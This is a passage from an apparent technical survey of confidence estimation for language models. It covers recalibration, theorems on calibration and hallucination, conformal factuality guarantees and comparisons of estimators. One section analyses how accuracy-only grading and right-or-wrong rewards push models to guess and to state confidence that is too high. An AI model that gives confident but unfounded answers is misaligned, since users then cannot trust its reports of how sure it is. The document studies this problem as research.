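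Temperature scaling has a single parameter. In the notation of Tian and colleagues, it raises each probability to a power $\beta$ and normalises again. With only "right" and "wrong" to choose between, that gives

$$g(p) = \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

A $\beta$ below 1 moves scores towards 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the Velmark answer's stated 0.95 becomes 0.81, and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and never moves a score across it, so it could not have turned the 0.6 of the ten answers into 0.4. It also leaves scores of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged, which may be why it did not improve the "True" scores that Tian and colleagues estimated from samples of ChatGPT's replies. Their ECE on popular misconceptions stayed at 0.47.

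The gain was large in some other tests. Tian and colleagues fitted $\beta$ on a fifth of their questions and measured the result on the rest. For ChatGPT's single stated guess, the ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.084 on science questions but rose slightly on trivia, from 0.068 to 0.076. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier used the method on a model whose probabilities had become much too extreme after further training on human ratings of its answers. A single temperature of 2.5 (a $\beta$ of 0.4) largely corrected the model's calibration on three different tests.

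If $A$ and $\beta$ are positive, both functions are monotone, so they preserve the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC, as the relabelling in the previous section did.

Some recalibration methods lose part of the ranking. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes one that sorts the checked answers into bins by score and gives each new answer the average quality of its bin. Answers in the same bin get the same score, which erases their original order.

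Recalibration also requires checked answers to questions that resemble future ones, even for methods that can rank answers without any labels.

### Access, labels and cost

An estimator that ignores the answer can still do well on the standard metrics, so this difference between estimators is easy to overlook. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. One simulated estimator gave every answer to a question the same score, which was the true probability of answering that question correctly. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A user can learn from such a score that the Velmark question is hard, but can't use it to choose between Harald, Olaf and Sven, because all three get the same number.

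Semantic entropy measures the spread of the sampled answers, so it gives the same score whichever answer is being judged. The share of samples that agree with a given answer can differ between Harald and Olaf. For the other kinds of estimator, whether the score varies with the answer depends on the prompt or on the token whose activations the probe uses. The table omits the answers, already checked for correctness, that any of these estimators needs for recalibration.

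| Family | Access | Labels | Cost per question | Question or answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | None | Almost none | The answer, including its wording; the question alone in one variant |
| Probability of "True" or "Yes" | Token probabilities, or repeated runs to estimate them | None, or about twenty worked examples | A second, shorter run | The answer for P(True); the question for P(I know) |
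| Stated confidence | Text | None for prompting; about 10,000 examples in Lin and colleagues' training | A few more words, or a second run | Usually the answer; the question if asked beforehand |
| Sampling agreement and semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities optional | None | About ten answers, plus comparisons of meaning | A given answer for agreement; the question for entropy |
| Probe | Hidden states, hence the weights | Thousands of labelled statements or questions; none for Burns and colleagues' variant | Almost none after training | The answer or the question, depending on the token |

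## What can be proved about confidence, errors and guarantees

There is a partial proof that training makes the probabilities of a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of existing text, match how often its answers are right. If they do match, nobody needs to recalibrate them. Developers usually train a base model further before release, on example dialogues and then on ratings or rewards.

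### Why next-word prediction favours calibration

Training on text minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a language model is the average of $-\ln P(y \mid x)$ over the texts $y$ that really followed $x$. Suppose that on many questions a base model gives 70% of its probability to answers with one meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and that this meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Now multiply the probability of every string with that meaning by 9/14 and rescale so that everything adds up to 1 again. The meaning's share falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the share of all other answers rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The average loss changes by

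$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.092 - 0.115 = -0.023$$

So the miscalibrated model could have lowered its loss with a simple change. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group a model's answers by meaning, or by any other rule, and define its confidence as the probability of the most probable group. That confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no change of this kind lowers the loss on that set.

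A real model may not have found every such improvement, so the theorem alone does not establish that base models are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues add two steps, but have proved only weaker versions of them. First, they assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Second, they argue that these adjustments are easy only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among meanings, though it doesn't have to identify which meaning is right. The model needs this prediction because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers rarer, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has written any answer.

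This account predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the final answer is hard to predict before the reasoning is done. The same is true after reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward instead of the cross-entropy loss.

Over 650 experiments tested these predictions on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems, using models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Confidence for each question was the share of 50 sampled answers that fell in the largest group with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, and more capable models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. Among three related Mistral models, the base model and a version trained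 on example dialogues were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training. Base models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but was often only a small plurality.

The result does not cover the models most people use. These have had reinforcement learning, and many also reason before they answer, so they fail one or both of its conditions. The result also covers only questions that resemble the training text. If people repeat a misconception in writing more often than they correct it, a model can lower its loss by giving the misconception a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions.

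### Errors from facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text very well must still make things up about some kinds of fact, if nothing is done to it after pretraining. These are arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Alan Turing devised an estimator, later published by I. J. Good, that uses the share of observations occurring exactly once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new. About 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text should therefore concern birthdays absent from the training text. If a model imitates the text well, about 20% of its own birthday statements will also concern such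 birthdays. The model has no data on these dates, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the bound to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". In their setting each question has one correct answer, drawn at random, and the training data contain no errors. With probability at least 99%,

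$$\text{err} \ge \rho - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6 \ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false. The singleton rate, $\rho$, is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With 10 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per question, the bound is about 15% minus $\delta$, rising to about 19% minus $\delta$ with a billion examples. With only 10,000 examples, the term in $N$ is about 0.9, so the bound is below zero and gives no information about the error rate.

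"Calibration" has a different meaning in this theorem. The term $\delta$ compares how often the model writes a text from a certain set with how often such a text occurs in the training distribution. The set contains the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability. A model that always says "I don't know" has a large $\delta$ if the training text is full of birthdays, but its confidence scores could still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. So when Kalai and colleagues write that a model which does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, they do not mean that its confidence scores must be wrong.

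The singleton bound is a special case of a link between writing falsehoods and failing to recognise them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible false ones. The link involves a test that is half valid texts, drawn from the training distribution, and half falsehoods, drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. The model serves as a classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The classifier can err by rejecting a valid text or by accepting a false one.

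The classifier can err by accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes each accepted one with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Accepted falsehoods therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

It can also reject a valid text. Suppose that a share $b$ of the valid text falls below the cutoff, which costs the classifier $b/2$. By the definition of $\delta$, the model gives at least $b - \delta$ of its own probability to texts below the cutoff. There are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts among them, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they can take up no more than $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest goes to falsehoods. Adding the two cases gives

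$$\text{err} \ge 2 \, \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate on the question "Is it valid?". If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier must do badly, and so the model must write false birthdays. The reverse reading offers less comfort than it seems to. A model with few errors does yield a good classifier by this recipe, but the classifier's test consists of random falsehoods. The model's own mistakes may be much harder to recognise.

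None of this makes hallucination inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The singleton bound also doesn't explain errors about facts that occur many times. Language models have been notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates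 whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

The errors covered by the theorem are the easy ones for confidence estimation to detect. A model that has no information about a birthday and imitates its training text well should spread its probability over many dates. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong answers, "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. An estimator that measures agreement between repeated answers would have flagged them.

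### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong grading

If a model's answers to such a question are scattered, the sensible reply is "I don't know". Whether further training teaches a model to give that reply depends on the grading. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, for some $t$ between 0 and 1. A model whose best answer is right with probability $q$ can expect to score

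$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q(1-t) - (1-q)t}{1-t} = \frac{q - t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $q > t$, so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$.

| Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy, which has no penalty for errors. The expected score is then $q$, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The last row is the earlier case where an error is 100 times as bad as having to do a check.

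Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. However, o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

Whether a simple safeguard looks useful can depend on the metric. In one test, a model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions.

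The argument explains why developers who compete on accuracy end up with models that guess. It doesn't explain why a model would misstate its confidence, since a model could give its best guess and add that it is 20% sure. The form of the training reward matters more for that. Hu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards degrades calibration. Such a reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer.

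### When a truth and a falsehood have the same distribution

Agreement and semantic entropy depend only on the probabilities of a model's different answers, not on what the answers are about. Such scores have a limit that no amount of sampling can remove.

Let $\pi_x$ be the list of probabilities, from highest to lowest, that the model gives to the different meanings of its answers to question $x$. Let $\pi_x(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$. The scores in question have the form $s(x,a) = f(\pi_x, \pi_x(a))$ for some function $f$. Suppose that $a$ is a true answer to $x$, that $a'$ is a false answer to $x'$, and that the model holds the two with the same distribution, so that $\pi_x = \pi_{x'}$ and $\pi_x(a) = \pi_{x'}(a')$. Then

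$$s(x,a) = f(\pi_x, \pi_x(a)) = f(\pi_{x'}, \pi_{x'}(a')) = s(x',a')$$

The two answers get the same score, whatever $f$ is. Any threshold accepts both or neither, and the pair counts as half a correct ranking in the AUROC.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions the same way every time, and 60 of those answers are false. A score based only on this consistency cannot separate the 60 false answers from the 540 true ones. Recalibration can lower the score of all 600 from 1 to 0.9, which matches their actual accuracy, but a user who can tolerate only 1% errors still has to reject them all. The proof does not show how many errors a model really repeats like this, so that has to be measured.

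Drawing more samples helps distinguish true answers from false ones only if the model's answer distributions differ. Suppose a model gives a true answer to one question with a probability of 1 and a false answer to another with a probability of 0.95. The false answer will appear in all ten samples about 60% of the time, so ten samples often fail to distinguish the two. A hundred samples almost always distinguish them, but no number of samples can if the false answer also has a probability of 1.

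The same proof applies to questions with several right answers. A model may split its answers evenly between two correct answers to one question, and between a correct answer and a wrong one to another. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the number of levels in the game Pac-Man as an example. A valid answer is either 256, the total, or 21, the number of levels before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor trained on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error. Combining several uncertainty measures did not solve the problem, but adding a separate classifier for ambiguous questions helped.

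The proof does not apply to probes, because they read the hidden states. The model computes its output probabilities from those states, and quite different states can produce the same probabilities for two questions. A probe could therefore distinguish a true answer from a false one even when the probabilities are the same. Only tests can show whether the states differ in a way related to truth.

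The proof doesn't apply to P(True) or stated confidence either, because the model's judgement of its answer can differ between $x$ and $x'$ even if the distributions match. That helps less, though, because the model is still judging its own answer, whereas a search engine, a database or a human expert can add information that the model lacks. Even a crude rule, such as trusting the model less on drug doses, falls outside the proof, because it uses the subject of the question.

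### How many checked answers a guarantee takes

A guarantee about errors doesn't require a theory of the model. It requires checked answers and a threshold. Fix the threshold before looking at the test answers, and suppose that a share $e$ of all the answers it accepts are wrong. Then $n$ accepted answers, drawn independently, contain no error with probability $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is 1% or more, this probability is at most $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 299$:

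$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

A sample of 299 accepted answers with no errors supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that under 1% of accepted answers are wrong. Supporting a claim of under 0.1% at the same confidence requires 2,995 answers with no errors.

More accepted answers are needed if some of them turn out to be wrong, and the number grows quickly. It can be calculated with the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson, which *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses for answers to mathematical problems. To support a claim that the error rate is under 1%, 473 accepted answers are needed if one is wrong, and 628 if two are. A threshold that accepts one answer in ten needs about ten times as many questions.

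The calculation no longer holds if someone tries several thresholds on the same checked answers and keeps the best, because one of them may look good by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false claim by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each needs 597 accepted answers without an error instead of 299. Alternatively, one can choose the threshold on one set of answers and test it on a fresh set, which needs no correction.

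All of these numbers hold only if the people who check the answers notice every error. If they miss half the errors, finding none in 299 answers supports only the claim that the error rate is under 2%. Mohri and Hashimoto, whose method comes next, found so many mistakes in earlier fact-checking by crowd-workers that they labelled their own data.

*COIN* (2025) applies bounds of this type to question answering. A user picks a tolerable error rate and a confidence level, such as 99%, and the method looks for a threshold that satisfies both. A related technique, conformal risk control, bounds an average loss instead, but its standard theorem requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold tightens. The error rate among accepted answers can either rise or fall. For example, if one threshold accepts ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold accepts only two of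 those ten, including the wrong one, the error rate rises from 10% to 50%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore uses a version whose guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the doubtful parts of an answer and keep the rest, rather than accepting or refusing the whole answer. A program splits the answer into single claims, scores each one, and removes those below a threshold. They choose the threshold by conformal prediction, a technique that uses scores on past cases to give a guarantee for the next one.

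For each of $n$ answers with checked claims, the method finds $r_i$, the lowest threshold for which the remaining claims are all true at that threshold and every higher one. To allow a share $\alpha$ of new answers to contain a falsehood, it sorts these values in ascending order and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. With 25 checked answers and $\alpha = 0.2$, that is the 21st value.

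The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the old cases and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. The new answer's safe threshold is unknown, but it is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking. It falls at or below the 21st with probability 21/26, or about 81%, and in that case every claim left in the answer is true.

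The proof does not depend on the quality of the claim scores, so even random scores would give the same guarantee, but the threshold would then remove many true claims along with the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. The best practical score was how often a claim recurred in five other answers. On biographies, filtering with this score raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half the claims. Some answers lost all their claims, including one about an athlete that was left with only a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine.

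An answer counts as correct even if all its claims have been deleted, so this guarantee differs from a bound on errors among accepted answers. A method that returned nothing for 80% of the questions and a false answer for half of the rest would still meet a 10% error target. Deleting single claims can also remove a step that a later part of an argument depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning in which claims depend on each other.

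The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of checked answers that could have been drawn. For $\alpha = 0.01$, 99 checked answers are enough, and the threshold is then the highest of their 99 values. But for 37% of such sets ($0.99^{99}$), that threshold lets through more than 1% of bad answers. To be 95% sure that the particular threshold in use keeps to the 1% limit, one again needs 299 checked answers. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, which used 25 answers to set the threshold, the share of correct answers varied between splits of the data with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

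### When the average holds and a subgroup fails

Suppose 95% of the questions put to a medical system are about common conditions, and 0.5% of its answers to these are wrong. The other 5% are about rare diseases, and 10% of its answers to those are wrong. The overall error rate is $0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 0.975\%$. The system meets a guarantee of "under 1%" even though one in ten of its answers about rare diseases is wrong.

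No method can fix this completely, because an exact guarantee for every input is impossible with finite data unless strong assumptions are made. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) restates this known result. A weaker guarantee, for features or groups chosen in advance, is possible but takes more data. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) divided its questions into 24 groups and repeated the calibration 100 times. On average each group came close to the target, but the results varied widely between runs. By the earlier calculation, showing an error rate under 1% in each of 24 groups takes 24 × 299 = 7,176 accepted answers without an error, and about twice as many for 95% confidence that all 24 claims hold together.

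Exchangeability also fails when the new questions come from a different distribution. The resulting loss in the guarantee has a simple bound, which *C-GRPO* (2026) states for its own method. Let $\epsilon$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. An event with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$ under the old distribution has a probability of at least $1 - \alpha - \epsilon$ under the new one. In that paper's tests, which moved from school mathematics to harder subjects, the guarantee weakened less than the bound allows. The bound is still discouraging for high-stakes use, because a shift of only 0.05 raises the guaranteed limit on the error rate from 1% to 6%, and a user rarely knows how large the shift is.

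A conformal guarantee can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the sampling temperature or the quantization (the numerical precision of the stored weights) after setting the threshold. Either change alters the scores and so breaks exchangeability. Across eight models, four benchmarks and twelve configurations, they found that tests with unchanged settings can substantially overstate how often the guarantee holds in use. A company that runs a model can change both settings without telling its customers, who would then be using thresholds set for the old configuration.

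## Comparisons of estimators on the same questions

A conformal guarantee holds even for random scores, but scores that rank answers better let a user keep more good answers. The results so far don't show which estimator ranks answers best, because each team tested its own method on its own models.

In 2024 Mahaut and colleagues ran all five kinds of estimator on the same eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, which had 7 to 47 billion parameters. Each came in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

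### True and false statements

For P(True), the researchers used T-REx, a collection of about 34,000 facts from Wikipedia, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. They turned each fact into a sentence, then made a false version by replacing the object with one from another fact with the same relation. For example, the false version of "Victor Hugo was born in France" was "Victor Hugo was born in China". They trained the probe on about 54,000 of these statements and tested every estimator on the other 13,600. Half the test statements were true, so random scores would have an AUPRC of 0.5.

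The probe beat sequence probability by 0.3 on average. It beat every other method by at least 0.1 in every model except the instruction-trained Mistral 7B, where stated confidence came close. Results for stated confidence and the probability of "Yes" varied widely between models. Both worked better after instruction training, as expected for methods that depend on the model doing what the prompt asks. Sequence probability always beat chance, but it beat the two prompting methods only in base models.

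This test has an advantage over most later ones because it needs no grading, since the researchers built each statement to be true or false. The true and false halves also share the same sentence patterns, so length and style can do little to improve a score.

This comparison used random falsehoods, such as that Victor Hugo was born in China, which are easier to doubt than a model's own errors because those tend to be plausible. As with the "Is it valid?" classifier in the previous section, success on random falsehoods doesn't guarantee success on the model's own mistakes. The probe also had an advantage over the other estimators because only it had been trained on tens of thousands of statements with falsehoods generated the same way. Its AUPRC was lower on facts from another source.

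### Questions without a proposed answer

Mahaut and colleagues used PopQA for P(I know). Its questions ask for a single fact about a person or thing, such as "What is George Rankin's occupation?" They trained the probe on about 11,000 questions and tested it on 2,800. Chance level ranged from 0.11 to 0.27, depending on the model.

The probe again came first, though its best AUPRC was about 0.1 lower than on statements. The other estimators scored close to chance or below it, except with the instruction-trained Falcon 40B. The researchers concluded that estimators without training are generally unreliable for P(I know).

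Even the probe's scores would be of limited use for deciding which questions to let a model answer. If the threshold were set to let through half of the questions a model can answer, most of the answers to the accepted questions would be wrong. An appendix that gives precision at fixed levels of recall shows that 48% would be right with the instruction-trained Falcon 40B, and between 25% and 37% with six of the other models. The base Falcon 40B has no usable figure, because its row repeats the one from the statement test. These numbers are rough, because the appendix and the main text differ somewhat on how many questions each model got right.

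The failure of at least two of the untrained methods is less informative than it looks. In this test, sequence probability was computed from the words of the question. "What is George Rankin's occupation?" consists mostly of words that recur in every question about an occupation, so the score depends on how predictable the phrasing and the name are. The result shows that the familiarity of a question's wording is a poor guide to whether the model can answer it. The probability of the model's answer might still be a good guide, but the test didn't compute it.

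The set-up was also unfavourable to sampling agreement. The researchers sampled ten completions of up to 25 tokens at a temperature of 1 and averaged an entailment score over all pairs. Kuhn and colleagues had found that a temperature of about 0.5 worked best, and a base model given a bare question may well produce rambling text. Nearly the same measure did very well in another comparison, described below.

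### Scores computed from the answer

Xia and colleagues tested ten estimators on eleven models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, among them Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o. The questions came from PopQA, SciQ (school science), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TriviaQA. They used 1,000 questions from each set for testing and another 2,000 for training the estimators that need labels. GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers left out sampling agreement because they compare scores across sampled answers in their other experiments.

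The first four numeric columns show AUROCs, averaged over the models each estimator could be applied to. The last column shows the ECE on PopQA.

| Estimator | SciQ | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | ECE, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer's last token | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Boosted probability | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Sequence likelihood of the answer | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
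| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Probe on the question's last token | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Separate text classifier | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Attention Score | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Hidden Score | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Sequence likelihood is the length-normalised probability of the answer, and boosted probability is a recent variant that treats dominant tokens specially. On PopQA, sequence likelihood had an AUROC of 0.84, while Mahaut and colleagues reported a near-chance result on questions from the same collection. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the models and metrics differ, but the gap is large. The obvious explanation is that Mahaut and colleagues scored the words of the question rather than those of the answer.

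The probe's big lead also disappears. Averaged over the four sets, the probe on the answer has an AUROC of 0.76, boosted probability 0.75, and P(True) and sequence likelihood 0.74 each. On TriviaQA the probe trails all three. It might have done better with a more careful setup, since Xia and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions per set and read the final layer, whereas Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from earlier layers. A user with the model's weights but only a few thousand labels would therefore gain little by ranking answers with a probe instead of sequence likelihood, which takes almost no extra computation. The probe's scores were much better calibrated on PopQA, but recalibrating sequence likelihood with the same labels could improve its calibration as well.

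Recalibration didn't work very well in this comparison. Platt scaling of sequence likelihood cut the ECE on PopQA only from 0.39 to 0.28 and slightly raised it on SciQ, from 0.08 to 0.10.

PopQA seems easy to rank because its questions vary so much in difficulty. The probe that uses only the question has an AUROC of 0.82. The text classifier reaches 0.78, although it is a small separate model that uses only the text of the question and answer. So a good part of the 0.88 probably comes from separating questions about famous people from questions about obscure ones.

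A high AUROC on hard questions can also be less useful than a lower one on easy questions. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and a user tolerates 5% errors among the accepted answers. If a model gets 30% of the questions right and the AUROC is 0.88, the best threshold accepts fewer than 5% of the questions. If it gets 80% right and the AUROC is only 0.75, the best threshold accepts about 22%. The accuracy gap between PopQA and SciQ in these tests was nearly as large as the one in this example. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so the percentages accepted are only illustrative.

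Stated confidence ranked answers worse than all the other estimators except the Attention and Hidden Scores. On PopQA, its ECE was 0.61, the highest in the table. The models got most of these questions wrong while stating high confidence. Two small Mistral models trained to reason before answering had a higher ECE of 0.71, though their stated confidence ranked answers slightly better than the other models' did.

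Stated confidence compares better with the other estimators in the results for GPT-4o alone. Only five of the estimators work with the limited token probabilities that OpenAI provides. Over all four question sets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.73, the text classifier and stated confidence 0.70 each, and sequence likelihood 0.68. The ECE of the raw scores was between 0.26 and 0.30 for stated confidence, sequence likelihood and P(True). Platt scaling reduced the ECE of sequence likelihood to 0.08. GPT-4o also graded its own answers, so any error it failed to recognise counted as a right answer.

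### Low calibration error with almost no ranking

The Attention Score and the Hidden Score have the lowest ECE in the table. The Attention Score summarizes the model's attention weights during an answer as one number, and the Hidden Score does the same with the hidden states. A logistic regression trained on graded answers then converts that number into a probability. The Attention Score had an ECE of 0.02 on SciQ and 0.05 on PopQA, but its AUROCs were only 0.55 and 0.61.

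If the raw number carries hardly any information, the regression outputs roughly the model's overall accuracy for every answer, which is close to the case of the ten answers that all scored 0.6.

The Attention Score is therefore a good baseline for the other estimators. On PopQA its Brier score was 0.20, and the probe on the answer did better, at 0.15. On the other three question sets, no estimator beat it by more than 0.01. On Natural Questions, for example, its Brier score was 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the probe on the answer and 0.53 for stated confidence. So on those three sets, a user who treated the raw scores as probabilities would have done about as well with the Attention Score, which barely changes from answer to answer. Several of the other scores contain more information, but a user has to recalibrate them to benefit from it.

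### A benchmark of almost thirty methods

Vashurin and colleagues built a benchmark on the LM-Polygraph software that covers almost thirty methods, including the sampling methods that Xia and colleagues left out. Four of its tasks are question answering: trivia (TriviaQA), questions about a conversation (CoQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8k). Other tasks are translation, summarisation and checking single claims. Most of the tests used two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B.

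The researchers' main metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a user withholds the most uncertain ones. For each possible number of withheld answers, one takes the average quality of the rest, which gives a curve, and compares the area under it with the areas for random and for perfect scores:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{estimator}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

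A PRR of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For the ten answers in the first section, five with a score of 0.9 and five with 0.6, the average over the curve is 0.73. Random scores would give 0.60 and perfect scores 0.89, so the PRR is about 0.45. The same scores have an AUROC of 0.71. Unlike the AUROC, the PRR also works when answers get partial credit, without a cutoff between right and wrong.

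On the four question-answering tasks, the plain product of the word probabilities had an average PRR of 0.43 with Stable LM and 0.48 with Mistral, and no other method had a higher average with either model. Semantic entropy had 0.35 and 0.43 and required roughly ten times as much computation. Vashurin and colleagues criticize many earlier papers for leaving out the product of probabilities and comparing new methods with weaker baselines.

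Answer length has a strong effect that the averages don't show. The next table gives the PRR for very short, medium and long outputs, pooled across all the question-answering, translation and summarisation tasks.

| Method | 1–2 characters | 7–24 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of word probabilities | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Average entailment between samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
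| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.03 |

When the answer is a single letter or name, extra samples add little to the probability that the model has already computed. Comparing samples by meaning works much better for a paragraph, where the product of the token probabilities mostly reflects the choice of wording. Some of this difference between short and long answers may come from the tasks, since most of the long outputs are translations and summaries.

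Average entailment between samples is essentially the agreement score that performed near chance in Mahaut and colleagues' test on PopQA. In Vashurin and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, it had a PRR of 0.63 with Stable LM and 0.67 with Mistral, and no method did better with either model. Their prompt included five worked examples, which show a base model how to give a short answer and stop. The prompt may not explain the whole difference between the results, because the questions also differed. But the near-chance result evidently doesn't hold for sampling agreement in general.

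In the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, P(True) had an average PRR on question answering of 0.03 with one base model and −0.03 with the other. They suspect that their models were too small for the method. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, found it about as good as sequence likelihood. The method's ranking depends on which model has to judge its own answers.

How well stated confidence works also depends on the model. The researchers treated three chat models as if they returned only text and compared the prompts of Tian and colleagues with sampling methods on TriviaQA, CoQA and MMLU. With Stable LM, the best prompt for stated confidence had an average PRR of 0.25, against 0.38 for the best sampling method. The figures were 0.31 and 0.36 with Mistral, and 0.40 and 0.42 with GPT-4o mini. On multiple-choice questions, however, GPT-4o mini's stated confidence was clearly better than sampling,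 with a PRR of 0.44 against 0.32. Having the models choose from a list of phrases such as "Highly likely" worked much worse than having them write a number.

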